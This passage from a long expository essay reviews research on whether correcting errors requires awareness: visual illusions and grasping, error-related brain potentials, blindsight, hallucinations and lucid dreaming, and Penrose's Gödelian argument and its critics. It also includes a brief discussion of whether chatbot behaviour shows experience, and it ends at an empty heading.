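Defenders of separate representations replied that the remaining effect on grip might come from the fingers avoiding the surrounding drawn circles as if they were obstacles, rather than from the illusion. Karl Kopiske and his colleagues tested this in 2016 with 144 people in four laboratories. The illusion did affect grip, and obstacle avoidance could not explain the effect.

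Whitwell, Goodale and colleagues used the original two-disc design to address another objection. Some critics had suggested that people look back and forth between the discs when they compare them, which strengthens the illusion, but look only at the target when they grasp it. Whitwell's team tracked the eyes and hands of 24 students as they picked up a disc and as they showed how big it looked by holding finger and thumb that far apart. On average, the discs had to differ by 2.6 mm to look the same size. The illusion changed the students' estimates by a similar amount but had no reliable effect on their grip, even after the team corrected for how strongly each response depended on real size. During the movement, the students divided their gaze between the discs in much the same way whether they were grasping or estimating, so where they looked could not explain the difference.

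The team's main tests used only 19 of the students, who made 24 grasps each. A failure to find an effect in 19 people is weaker evidence than a reliable effect in 144, so this experiment does not restore the claim that grip is immune to the Ebbinghaus illusion. But it makes differences in gaze an unlikely explanation of the 1995 results.

Smeets and colleagues think that people grasp an object by aiming the finger at one edge and the thumb at the other, and that both sides are wrong to assume they use its size. To test this, the team had 12 people touch an object through prisms that shifted its image one way when they used the finger and the other way when they used the thumb. In an earlier experiment with 8 people, this training had changed the opening of the hand in grasping by 1.2 cm. When people only indicated the object's size, the difference was −0.1 cm, not a reliable effect. The training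 had apparently changed where people aimed each digit but not how large the object looked.

If Smeets is right, people grip accurately because grip depends on the positions of an object's edges, which most size illusions do not distort, and not because they have corrected the illusion. Smeets thinks the Ebbinghaus figure affects grip because, unusually, it distorts positions as well as size. Smeets's account also explains why illusions affect some parts of an action and not others. In the Ponzo illusion, where converging lines make one object look larger than another, people open their hands correctly but lift with the wrong initial force.

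On any of these accounts, the participants went on misjudging the discs while they handled them, choosing discs according to the illusion even when their grip did not follow it. This is the reverse of the Müller-Lyer case, in which measuring the lines corrects the judgement.

### Noticing one's own slips

People who press the wrong key often know it within a fraction of a second. Researchers find two waves when they average electrical activity recorded from the scalp over many errors. The error-related negativity, or ERN, is a negative swing over the front and middle of the head that peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after the wrong response. The error positivity, or Pe, follows further back on the head at about 200 to 500 milliseconds and lasts longer.

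In 2001 Sander Nieuwenhuis and his colleagues asked people to look away from a spot that suddenly appeared to one side. People often glance at the spot by mistake before looking the other way. Klein and colleagues explain that these glances are easy to overlook because they are short and corrected at once. Nieuwenhuis found an ERN of the same size whether or not people reported the error, whereas the Pe depended on whether they had noticed it. The ERN therefore seemed to signal errors even when people were unaware of them. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, explain that this would be remarkable because the brain would have to register both what the person should have done and what the person did, without the person being aware that the two differed.

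Later studies had conflicting results. Shalgi and Deouell count eleven that found no reliable difference in the ERN between noticed and unnoticed errors, and six in which the ERN was larger for noticed ones. Small samples may explain some of the conflict. One brain-imaging team at first found no difference in the region thought to produce the ERN, but found one after pooling three studies with 56 participants. Small samples cannot explain everything, though, because in several studies unnoticed errors produced a clearly larger wave than correct responses did.

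Shalgi and Deouell suspected that people had half noticed many "unnoticed" errors but not reported them. In their experiment, participants judged after each response whether it had been correct, then bet money on that judgement. After an error, the ERN was large if people bet heavily that they had been wrong, but no larger than after a correct response if they bet heavily that they had been right. Uncertain judgements produced an ERN of intermediate size. Shalgi and Deouell concluded that the ERN is not evidence of error detection without awareness.

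People are most confident that they were right when they have the least evidence of an error. By selecting those trials in the betting experiment, Shalgi and Deouell may have selected the trials on which the brain had detected nothing. The ERN and awareness would then both be missing for the same reason. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor* (2020) points out that the process behind the ERN may itself trigger awareness, so a larger ERN would go with more awareness even if the process didn't need awareness to run.

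In 2013, Lucie Charles and her colleagues showed people a digit, masked it almost immediately, and asked them to compare it with 5. Participants also said whether they had seen the digit and whether they thought their answer was wrong. An ERN appeared only on trials where they had seen the digit. When they said they had not seen it, they could still tell their wrong answers from their right ones slightly better than chance. The team proposed that people judge their performance in two ways, by consciously evaluating the particular response and by unconsciously estimating how likely an answer is to be right. As with blindsight, a critic can argue that some of the "unseen" digits were faintly seen.

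Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, looked for awareness without an ERN. Participants had to identify the middle letter in a row by pressing one of three keys. The letters on either side always called for a different key, and the experimenters told participants that responding to those letters was a mistake. On a third of trials there was no middle letter, only a mask. Participants could not know the right answer on these trials, but they could work out that pressing the key for the outer letters was an error.

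They recognised 82% of these errors. Their brain activity showed no reliable ERN compared with correct responses (a difference of −0.08 microvolts), but a clear Pe of 2.43 microvolts. When they pressed one of the other two keys, they had an even chance of being right. They mostly said they were unsure, and the Pe was smaller, at 1.54 microvolts. Dumsky and colleagues think this fits the idea that the Pe tracks how much evidence of an error has built up, and that people become aware of the error when the evidence passes a criterion.

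The result has two weaknesses. The main analysis left out 12 of the 33 participants because they recognised too few of the errors that mattered. The absence of an ERN also depends on which correct responses the errors are compared with. The team found no ERN when it used correct responses to a letter visible for 133 milliseconds, but a reliable difference of −0.55 microvolts when it used correct responses to a letter visible for 250 milliseconds. It attributes this to differences between the two sets of correct responses. The experiment still makes it likely that people can become aware of an error with little or no ERN. In this case they did so by applying a rule to the key they had just pressed, and a simple program could apply the same rule.

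### Which steps of recovery need awareness

The strongest evidence is for detecting a mismatch and immediately changing behaviour without awareness. The hand following a shifted light and the eye turning back from the wrong side both depart from a course and return to it, and neither result depends on a particular interpretation of the ERN. In both cases the person has a fixed goal, and the correction lasts only as long as the movement.

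None of these experiments shows anyone finding the source of an error without awareness. The arm can reach a shifted light without the brain working out whether the light moved or the aim was poor, because the same adjustment corrects either error. The source matters more for what Shalgi and Deouell call mistakes, in which a person lacks the information or method needed for the right answer, as opposed to slips, in which the person has what is needed but acts too fast. Nearly all the research on the ERN concerns slips. Klein and colleagues note that people usually notice 90% or more of their errors in simple tasks, such as Dumsky's when every letter is visible, but often miss errors that come from misunderstanding a situation, because they make them with high confidence. The usual answer to the bat-and-ball problem is an error of that kind.

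Nor is there much evidence that people revise a judgement without awareness. DB pointed to the light and went on believing that he had seen nothing. The people who grasped the discs went on choosing them according to the illusion. The closest thing to a revised judgement is the slight success of Charles's participants in picking out wrong answers about digits they had not seen, though they were judging because the experimenters had asked them to. (Whether unseen information could give anyone a reason to believe something is a separate dispute among philosophers.)

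A lasting change of approach seems to go with awareness of the error. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (Kirschner, Humann and colleagues, 2020), 63 people judged whether numbers were above or below 55, while watching for repeated numbers and two special ones that called for a different key. After every response, they said whether it had been correct. They made errors on 13% of trials and did not notice 42% of these. Their next response was 11.5 milliseconds slower after errors they had noticed, but not reliably slower after unnoticed ones.

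Slowing down is only modest evidence of a better strategy. Kirschner and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy after either kind of error, and people were more affected by the misleading size of the printed numbers after noticed errors. The team also analysed noticed and unnoticed errors separately, and a reliable effect in one analysis but not the other does not establish that the two differ reliably. Several earlier studies found more slowing after noticed errors, while others found no slowing or found that people sped up.

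A patient known as GY provides the clearest failure to use unseen information flexibly. Navindra Persaud and Cowey asked him to give the opposite of the correct answer, such as "right" for an arrow that points left. According to Derrien and colleagues, GY did well when asked for the correct answer about stimuli in his blind field, but was at chance when asked for the opposite. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* instead reports that his performance got worse as the contrast of the stimuli increased. If so, a stronger signal made GY more likely to give the answer he was meant to avoid. Either result is surprising, because he could in principle have guessed silently as usual and then said the reverse. His failure to do this suggests that the information could drive a direct response but was not available to him as a guess he could reason from. But this is one man, whose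 brain was damaged when he was young and may have reorganised itself in unusual ways.

Researchers and philosophers also often say that people do not use unseen information spontaneously. The standard evidence is that patients with blindsight guess about what they have not seen only when an experimenter insists. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since an overcautious patient with faint conscious vision would behave the same way. Two cases also count against the claim. A monkey without a primary visual cortex learned, with daily training, to use vision for a wide range of behaviour, though it could not report what it experienced. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues described a man who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of the brain. He walked down a cluttered corridor, avoiding obstacles that nobody had told him about, and said that he had not seen them. The findings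 fit a narrower claim better. People can use unseen information for movements they are already making, but nobody has clearly shown them using it to form a new plan.

Even when correction fails without awareness, the cause may not be a lack of experience. Block's objection to earlier arguments from blindsight also applies to GY, who likewise lacked free access to information about the arrow.

### From unconscious processing to machines

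In June 2026 the neuroscientists Vanessa Hadid, Karim Jerbi and John Krakauer used this research to argue against attributing experience to chatbots, in The Transmitter's *The illusion of AI consciousness*. They point out that people do many skilled and appropriate things without awareness. Baseball players anticipate a pitch from small movements of the pitcher's body that they could not describe. Someone jostled at a party steadies a drink without noticing the adjustment. Some patients with blindsight can identify the emotion on a face they say they cannot see. They argue that since human behaviour can be intelligent and emotionally fitting without experience, a chatbot's sympathetic reply is not evidence that it feels anything. AlphaGalileo's *Intelligent, but not conscious* quotes Jerbi, who calls confusing intelligence with consciousness "one of the great traps" in people's relationship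 with AI.

The argument gives a reason not to infer experience from behaviour alone. It does not show that chatbots lack experience, although the essay in The Transmitter states flatly that nothing in them feels loneliness or care. That claim needs a further argument, which the essay bases on differences in design. It says that consciousness in the brain is widely thought to depend on signals that circulate through distributed networks and on the brain's representing its own states, whereas language models apply statistical patterns learned from text. The essay also acknowledges that researchers do not agree on how consciousness arises. The differences in design are therefore a reason to doubt that chatbots have experience, but nobody can yet say which differences matter.

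The human examples are also much simpler than the behaviour they are meant to explain. If Phillips is right about blindsight, the most striking example is actually weak conscious vision. The steadied drink and the hand that follows a shifted light are safer examples, but they are brief adjustments within an action the person consciously chose. A chatbot can hold a long conversation and apply a correction several replies after receiving it. Nobody has shown a person doing anything comparable without awareness, so the human research cannot by itself establish that such behaviour is possible without experience.

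People seem to need awareness to reverse an answer or change their approach, but a chatbot's ability to do both doesn't show that it is aware. A program a few lines long can read the direction of an arrow and print the opposite, which is the task that GY failed, and hardly anyone would say that the program sees the arrow.

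## Hallucinations people see through and hallucinations they believe (1980s to now)

Hallucination is in some ways the reverse of blindsight, because the person has a vivid experience of an object that isn't there. Some people who hallucinate know that the object isn't there, and others are sure that it is. Both groups are conscious of what they hallucinate, so being conscious isn't enough to correct such errors.

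### Visions after sight loss

In 1760 the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described the visions of his grandfather, Charles Lullin, an 89-year-old magistrate. After cataract surgery, Lullin began to see men, women, birds and buildings that were not there. According to *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, he remained fully conscious and knew that his mind had created the visions.

Doctors now use the term Charles Bonnet syndrome for visual hallucinations in people who have lost sight, when the cause is not dementia or psychiatric illness. The visions range from flashes and coloured patterns to faces, animals and moving scenes. Some last for seconds and others are continuous. *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome* gives an estimate of about 47 million people affected worldwide, or around 20% of those with moderate to severe visual impairment.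 The most widely accepted explanation is that the visual areas of the brain become overactive when they lose their input and generate images by themselves.

In most descriptions of the syndrome, patients know their visions are unreal, but this is partly a matter of definition. *It Is All One-Sided*, for example, includes this insight in its definition, so a doctor who followed it would give a different diagnosis to a patient who believed the visions. The descriptions therefore don't show how many people who have visions after losing their sight believe them. They do show that people can hallucinate vividly and still know that what they see is unreal.

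A patient can also know that a vision is unreal without knowing what causes it. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome associated with unilateral vision loss* reports that patients who have never heard that eye disease can cause hallucinations may fear that they have psychosis or dementia. These patients have detected the mismatch and revised their judgement, but they have attributed the visions to the wrong cause. A doctor can correct this by explaining the real cause, though the visions may continue. Restoring sight, for instance by removing a cataract, can stop them.

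### Knowing that one is dreaming

In an ordinary dream, people may talk to a dead relative or find an extra room in their house without suspecting anything. They have experiences and can reason about what is happening, but they rarely ask whether it is real. Most realize they were dreaming only when they wake. Even the belief that they have woken can be wrong, because people sometimes dream that they wake up, think back over the dream they have supposedly left, and start getting dressed.

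In a lucid dream, the sleeper knows they are dreaming. In 2016 David Saunders and his colleagues pooled 50 years of surveys and estimated that 55% of people have had at least one. Sceptics used to suggest that these people had briefly woken up, or had added the insight when they remembered the dream. In 1975 Keith Hearne, a psychologist at the University of Hull, tested these explanations by asking Alan Worsley, an experienced lucid dreamer, to move his eyes from side to side in an agreed pattern as soon as he knew he was dreaming. Most vivid dreams occur in REM sleep, when the eyes can move but most other muscles cannot. The pattern appeared in the recordings while Worsley's brain waves and slack muscles still indicated REM sleep. Stephen LaBerge and his colleagues at Stanford University independently obtained such signals from five people and published the results in 1981.

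Lucid dreamers can also answer questions. In 2021 Karen Konkoly and her colleagues reported tests of 36 people in four countries. The experimenters asked simple questions, such as 8 minus 6, and the sleepers replied by moving their eyes or facial muscles. Of 158 attempts during lucid dreams that the sleepers had signalled, 18% got a correct answer, 3% got a wrong one, and most of the rest got no response. With so few wrong answers, the correct ones are unlikely to be luck. At least some lucid dreamers can remember an instruction, do a sum and report the answer without waking.

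Researchers know much less about what makes a dreamer lucid. In 2009 Ursula Voss and colleagues found more fast electrical activity, at around 40 cycles per second, over the front of the head in lucid dreams. But they had recordings from only three lucid dreamers, and tiny eye movements also produce fast signals that are easy to mistake for brain activity. In 2012 Martin Dresler and colleagues scanned the brain of one lucid dreamer and found increased activity in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex. In 2025 Çağatay Demirel and colleagues pooled recordings from several laboratories and removed more of the interference from eye movements. They found minimal differences at the scalp between lucid and ordinary REM sleep, although their estimates of activity in particular brain areas did differ.

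Despite these small samples, lucid dreams make a cleaner comparison than Charles Bonnet syndrome, because the same person can have an ordinary dream and a lucid one in a single night. Lucid dreams still feel real (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024, *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*), so insight does not depend on the dream looking less convincing.

### Psychosis and Anton syndrome

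Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve hallucinations and delusions (false beliefs that a person holds despite the evidence). Between 60% and 80% of people with schizophrenia hear voices (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026, *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies*). Many patients believe the voices come from real speakers, but others recognise them as part of an illness, and a patient's view can change over time.

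Psychiatrists often use "insight" more broadly than this. In 1990 the British psychiatrist Anthony David argued that it has three parts: recognising that one has an illness, regarding unusual experiences as symptoms, and accepting treatment. A patient can take medicine to please a relative and still believe the voices are real, so a high score on a general insight scale does not prove that the patient recognises them as hallucinations.

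The psychologist Richard Bentall proposed in 1990 that telling one's own thoughts and mental images from outside events is a metacognitive skill, and that people hallucinate when it fails. Kumar, Soren and Chaudhury (2009), in *Hallucinations*, review studies in which people who hallucinate tend to attribute their own thoughts to an external source. But people with Charles Bonnet syndrome see things that seem to be out there and still judge correctly that they are not. So a failure of whatever brain mechanism separates imagery from perception cannot fully explain why people believe their hallucinations.

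In Anton syndrome, people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. The Austrian neurologist Gabriel Anton described the condition in the 1890s. One of his patients, a seamstress called Ursula Mercz, noticed that she had trouble finding words but not that she was blind. Such patients may walk into furniture or describe a visitor's clothes wrongly, but they attribute these errors to something other than blindness, such as poor lighting.

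It is unclear whether people with Anton syndrome have visual experiences. In 1995 Georg Goldenberg and his colleagues described a blind patient who seemed to form visual images from sounds and touches and mistake these images for sight. Other researchers think the damage stops information about the visual system from reaching the parts of the brain that produce speech, so the patient makes up answers. If so, the patient falsely believes they can see and may have no visual experience at all. Ordinary dreams and psychosis are therefore better evidence that people can have vivid experiences and fail to correct them.

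### Teaching people to hear absent tones

Conditioning can produce something like a hallucination in healthy people. After repeatedly seeing a light and hearing a tone together, a person may report a tone when only the light appears. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments of this kind, whose results vary widely. One early study of tones and colours found no effect, while a later study produced at least one conditioned hallucination in up to 95% of participants. In another early experiment, Howells told participants that they would keep their jobs only if they judged the colour of a screen accurately while tones played. They reported more conditioned hallucinations than participants in the study that found no effect, but the threat may have changed only what they were willing to report.

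Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, used the method to compare four groups, 59 people in all: 15 who had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 who had a similar illness but did not hear voices, 15 who heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and 15 who had neither voices nor a diagnosis. Each person saw a checkerboard and listened for a faint 1,000-hertz tone in noise. The experimenters had already measured how loud the tone had to be for that person to detect it. At the start of the 360 trials, they often played it at that volume so that people learned to expect a tone with the checkerboard. Later, more of the trials had a fainter tone or none.

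All four groups sometimes reported a tone when there was none. People who heard voices in daily life did this more often, whether or not they had a diagnosis, and were more confident that they had heard it. The groups differed only on trials with no tone or with one that people would detect only a quarter of the time. People with more severe hallucinations outside the laboratory also reported hearing a tone more often when there was none.

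Participants might have said "yes" without hearing anything, but brain scans showed more activity in tone-responsive areas when they reported a tone that wasn't there than when they correctly reported none. This suggests that they heard something, but it does not prove that the checkerboard made them hear it. The background noise may by chance have sounded like a tone on some trials, which could explain both the activity and the reports.

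Powers and his colleagues fitted a model to the responses in which people combine what they expect with what they hear. A parameter called ν (the Greek letter nu) sets the weight of the expectation. In simplified form,

belief = (ν × expectation + evidence) / (ν + 1).

Suppose that earlier trials have taught a listener to expect a tone with a probability of 0.8, and that the sound on a trial without a tone suggests a probability of 0.1. If ν is 1, the expectation and the sound count equally, and the listener's belief in a tone is 0.45. If ν is 3, the expectation counts three times as much as the sound, and the belief is 0.625. A listener who says "yes" whenever the belief is above 0.5 will correctly say "no" when ν is 1, but will report a tone that wasn't played when ν is 3.

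In the fitted model, ν, the weight given to expectations, was higher in people who heard voices, with or without a diagnosis. The model also estimated how changeable people believed the link between checkerboard and tone was. People with psychosis were slower to recognise that the link was changing, whether or not they heard voices.

This suggests that having hallucinations and failing to revise beliefs have partly different causes. But Powers and his colleagues did not compare people who believed their voices with people who saw through them. The voice-hearers without a diagnosis explained their voices metaphysically, so they did not necessarily have insight just because they were not ill. The groups did not differ reliably in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, though with about 15 people in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

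### Later tests of the expectation theory

Larger studies have found a similar link between hallucinations and expectations. Kafadar and colleagues (2022), in *Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility*, tested 249 people who hallucinated and 209 who did not. The number of tones people reported hearing when none had played was most closely related to the severity of their recent hallucinations. When 40 of them repeated the test, these false reports and the weight people gave their expectations had both changed in line with how often they heard voices. The tendency to hear absent tones seems to vary with a person's current condition.

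Benrimoh, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for Reduced Sensory Precision and Increased Reliance on Priors*, replaced the tone with a spoken nonsense word, such as "dob". Their 88 participants had no psychotic illness. Again, those more prone to hallucinate more often reported hearing a word when there was none, but they also needed a louder voice to detect one that was present. Poor evidence from the senses may therefore contribute to hallucinations, as it seems to in Charles Bonnet syndrome.

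The link is also weaker than the 2017 experiment might suggest. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, registered their plan in advance and tested 447 people online. On average, people one standard deviation more prone to hallucinate relied on expectations only about an eighth of a standard deviation more. *Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal hallucinations* even found that prone people made fewer false reports of conditioned speech, though it describes the evidence as uncertain.

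Medcalf-Bell and her colleagues pooled 15 studies, with 1,391 participants, in which people listened for a voice in noise. People who hallucinated, or were prone to, had a lower criterion for saying that they heard one, by 0.56 standard deviations. An over-weighted expectation would lower the criterion, but so would a greater willingness to say "yes". In *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025) used simulations to show that slow updating alone does not produce the usual pattern of frequent and confident false reports. The simulated listener also has to start with a bias towards expecting a signal. They also found that standard tasks cannot reliably separate the models that do produce the pattern, so over-weighted expectations remain a plausible but unproven cause of hallucinations.

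### How people find out

People cannot always tell a hallucination from a perception by how sure they feel. Dijkstra and her colleagues asked people to look for a faint pattern while imagining the same pattern. Imagining it made them more likely to report seeing it, and their confidence rose too. When questioned at the end of the experiment, they still showed some general awareness that imagining had influenced them. People can know that they tend to make errors without being able to pick out the individual errors.

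People who recognise a hallucination often rely on other evidence. They may notice that the scene is implausible, such as a row of tiny people in costume on the windowsill. They may use another sense, as Macbeth does when he tries to grasp the dagger, or ask someone else what is there. They can also check whether the thing responds to their actions as a real object would. A real chair, for example, stays put and shows a different side as the viewer walks around it. LaBerge advised people who suspected they were dreaming to read some text, look away and read it again, because writing in dreams tends to change.

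A check helps only if it can contradict the hallucination. Suppose a woman with failing sight sees a visitor in a chair and thinks it equally likely that he is real or imaginary. She reaches out and feels a hand. If she would feel a real visitor's hand 99% of the time and an imaginary one's 2% of the time, the probability that he is real rises to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.02), or 98%. But if her hallucinations are so rich that she would feel an imaginary hand 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.60), or 62%.

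Most checks fail this way in dreams, because the dreamer also dreams the hand and any witnesses. A person with psychosis usually has real witnesses but may believe that they are lying. People without psychosis may show a mild form of the same resistance to correction. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* reports that hallucination-prone people listening to distorted speech relied more on their own expectations and benefited less from correct outside cues.

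### Training people to check

In the 2000s Steffen Moritz and Todd Woodward developed metacognitive training, group sessions that teach people with psychosis to question their conclusions. In one exercise, a drawing appears a few lines at a time and participants decide what it depicts. Those who answer early often get it wrong, and the group discusses the risks of deciding on too little evidence. In other exercises, participants practise looking for alternative explanations and changing their minds. The training mainly teaches people to check their beliefs, not to test individual voices or visions.

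The benefits seem real but modest, and estimates of their size depend on which trials are counted. In 2016 Carolin Eichner and Fabrice Berna pooled 15 studies and found that training reduced delusions by 0.41 standard deviations compared with control groups. When they used only the studies with a low risk of bias, the figure fell to 0.18 and was no longer statistically reliable. In 2022 Danielle Penney and her colleagues analyzed 40 studies, including some without random assignment, and found improvements of 0.69 standard deviations in delusions and 0.26 in hallucinations.

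A larger effect on delusions makes sense if the training helps people correct their judgement while the voices continue. But Penney and her colleagues found an improvement of only 0.16 in the thinking biases the programme targets. If the delusions eased because patients got better at checking their judgement, one would expect a larger change in those biases. The training may also work in other ways, for example by making patients less distressed or more willing to discuss their beliefs.

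### Whether insight needs experience

Ordinary dreamers and many people with psychosis have vivid experiences and still believe that what they perceive is real. Experience is therefore not sufficient for correction, though it may still be necessary. Charles Bonnet patients, lucid dreamers and people who gained insight while recovering from psychosis were all conscious when they recognised their errors, so these cases do not test whether someone could correct such errors without experience.

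Someone who thinks consciousness is needed to correct errors can also reply that insight is itself conscious. On this view, the conscious thought that the voice or scene is unreal corrects the error, and experiencing the hallucination was never supposed to be enough to correct it. This reply fits what happens in lucid dreams. When a dreamer becomes lucid, the dream goes on, but the dreamer has a new conscious thought and can act on it by signalling to the experimenter.

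But, as with blindsight, researchers cannot use these cases to separate the effect of experiencing the thought from the effect of having access to it. They also identify insight by asking people or agreeing on a signal with them. These methods detect only insight that a person can report, so they would miss any that guided behaviour without awareness.

Some patients behave as if they had insight of that kind. In 1911 the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler described people with schizophrenia who did not act on their delusions. A patient might say that the nurses were poisoning the food and then eat it without hesitation. Perhaps such a patient has unconsciously registered that the food is safe. But the patient may instead consciously doubt the delusion without saying so, or may be hungry enough to take the risk.

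## Penrose on correcting mathematical mistakes (1989 to now)

A mathematician who doubts a result can go back over the proof line by line, which is a better check than a dreamer has. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the British mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians recognise their mistakes because they understand what they are doing, and that understanding requires awareness. He thought that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that no computation can reproduce this understanding. The philosopher John Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961, but Penrose's is the best known.

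### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a program can check whether each line of a proof follows them. It is sound if it proves only truths, and consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Penrose concentrated on statements that a particular computation will never stop. Like some other famous problems, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes can be put in this form: a program searching for an exception will never stop.

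The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that a sound formal system F captures everything human mathematicians can prove.
2. We can construct a statement from F, its Gödel sentence G(F), and see that it is true.
3. F cannot prove G(F).
4. So we can see a truth that F cannot prove, and F does not capture us.

To construct such a statement, we number all possible programs, then write one that takes a number *n* and searches F's proofs for a proof that program *n*, given its own number as input, never stops. Our program stops if and only if it finds one. It has a number too, *k*. If it stopped when given *k*, it would have found a proof in F that it never stops, and F would have proved something false. F is sound, so the program never stops. The statement "Program *k*, given *k*, never stops" is therefore true, but F cannot prove it, because the program would have found the proof and stopped.

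In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Feferman (1995) sets out what the theorem requires of F. A program must be able to recognise F's axioms and check its rules, and F must contain a modest amount of arithmetic. F must also be consistent, but it does not have to be right about everything. If a program stops, F can prove this by writing out the run, so a consistent F cannot also prove that the program never stops. Feferman also corrected several technical slips in Penrose's account of the theorem. Penrose accepted the corrections, and both agreed that the slips did not by themselves undermine the argument.

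F can prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. The mathematician's only advantage over F is therefore knowing that F is consistent, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, doubts that anyone would know this. If human reasoning is a computation, F could be as complicated as the brain, and people might be unable to tell whether it was consistent. Penrose had already argued in *Shadows of the Mind* that we would recognise F's axioms as true, and that mathematicians would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain does not consist of axioms and rules that a person can inspect. Logicians can convert it into a formal system that reaches the same conclusions, but one "rule" of that system may be as complicated as the whole simulation.

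Chalmers accepts a weaker conclusion, that mathematicians do not use a procedure they can know to be sound. They could still be using a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics in the journal *Psyche*, conceded that this was logically possible but thought it far-fetched, because such a procedure would have to handle very abstruse mathematics correctly, and our ancestors' survival never depended on that. He thought natural selection had favoured a general capacity to understand instead. This makes the hidden procedure seem less likely, but it is a judgement about evolution, not a proof from Gödel's theorem. Gödel himself was more cautious than Penrose. Feferman quotes him as saying that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that are absolutely unsolvable.

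### Penrose's second argument

Chalmers found another argument in the same book, one that does not require anyone to inspect F. In it, a mathematician supposes "I am F", meaning that F captures all her powers of proof. She trusts her own reasoning, so on this supposition F must be sound. F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", must then be sound too, so its Gödel sentence G(F′) must be true. But on the same supposition she can prove only what F′ can prove, and F′ cannot prove G(F′). She has reached a conclusion that she should be unable to reach, so she is not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

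Chalmers called this argument more novel and interesting than the first, but he thought Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption for the contradiction. He adapted a suggestion by Daryl McCullough to show that the mathematician's certainty of her own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. Let S be the statement "I do not believe S". If she believed S, she would believe both that she believed it and that she did not, which is a contradiction. She is certain that she believes no contradictions, so she concludes that she does not believe S. But that is S, so she now believes S. The argument doesn't assume that she is a computer, so a mind that no computer could match would fall into the same contradiction if it were certain of its own soundness.

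Penrose replied that the paradox arises only if she can judge every kind of statement. If she asserts only that particular computations never stop, she can trust her own assertions without contradiction, because S is not a statement of that kind. He gave the example of an imaginary system that always answers correctly whether a computation stops. No computer could do this, but the system could consistently believe that its answers were right.

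Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, formalised the second argument and found that it needs notions of truth and provability that apply even to statements about truth and provability. Penrose's restriction covers what the mathematician asserts, but his argument also has her reason about whether she is F and whether F is sound. Koellner built a system, DTK, that can express such reasoning. In DTK, Penrose's argument is invalid. Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable there, but neither half can be proved or refuted, including the claim that the mind surpasses every machine. Koellner also gives reasons to think that no plausible change in the theory of truth would rescue Penrose's argument.

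### Mathematicians make mistakes

The computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked the assumption of soundness more directly. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, points out that one mistake is enough to show that a mathematician is not a sound system. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours can colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians did not learn of the flaw until Percy Heawood published it in 1890. An algorithm that reasoned as mathematicians do would sometimes make similar mistakes, and Penrose's argument does not rule out such an algorithm.

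McDermott adds that a computer can follow exact rules and still contradict itself. He imagines a program that responds to any statement P by printing "P and not-P". So if scientists showed a mathematician the program that produced her thoughts, she would have no reason to believe that all its conclusions were true. Without that belief, she could not conclude that its Gödel sentence was true.

Penrose answered this objection in a section of his 1996 reply called "The issue of errors". He accepted that mathematicians often make mistakes, but said that these are correctable. Even Kempe's failed proof contributed to the one that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976. Penrose thought that mathematicians work mainly with ideas, which symbols express imperfectly, and that these ideas give them an impersonal standard. With enough time and perseverance, they can normally tell whether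 an argument meets it. Penrose asked how a mere computation could have access to this standard if Gödel's theorem shows that it goes beyond computation. He wrote that, for mathematicians, relating to the standard "seems to require use of their conscious minds".

But a computation can correct its mistakes by a standard that no sound formal system fully captures. Suppose a program works down the list of all programs, labeling each one "never stops". As it goes, it also runs the programs it has already labeled, a little further each time, and removes the label from any that stops. It only runs other programs and changes labels, but it eventually removes every false label and never removes a true one. The programs that keep their labels forever are exactly the ones that never stop, and no sound formal system can prove this of all of them.

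Penrose could reply that nothing in this program identifies which of its remaining claims are safe. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program will go on asserting it forever without a reason, whereas a mathematician who proves it can be sure. This difference is real, but relying on it makes the argument depend on certainty again rather than on the ability to correct errors. Penrose called such conclusions "unassailable", and McDermott asks how anyone would recognise one. Publication in a good journal doesn't guarantee that a result is correct, because some published errors have gone unnoticed for more than a century. If "unassailable" just means that a mathematician feels certain, the conclusion could still be wrong.

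Penrose also argued that no computational procedure could filter out all the errors. McDermott considers a generous version of this idea, in which mathematicians spend 500 years solving a problem and another 500 looking for errors, and any answer they still accept is right. He agrees that an algorithm this reliable would have to leave some truths unproved. But to find one, people would need a program that simulated the whole mathematical community and its surroundings, and they would have to know that it was reliable. The code for one brilliant artificial mathematician would not be enough. Penrose needs a truth that people can easily see but the algorithm cannot prove, and this construction does not supply one.

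### A robot that revises its beliefs

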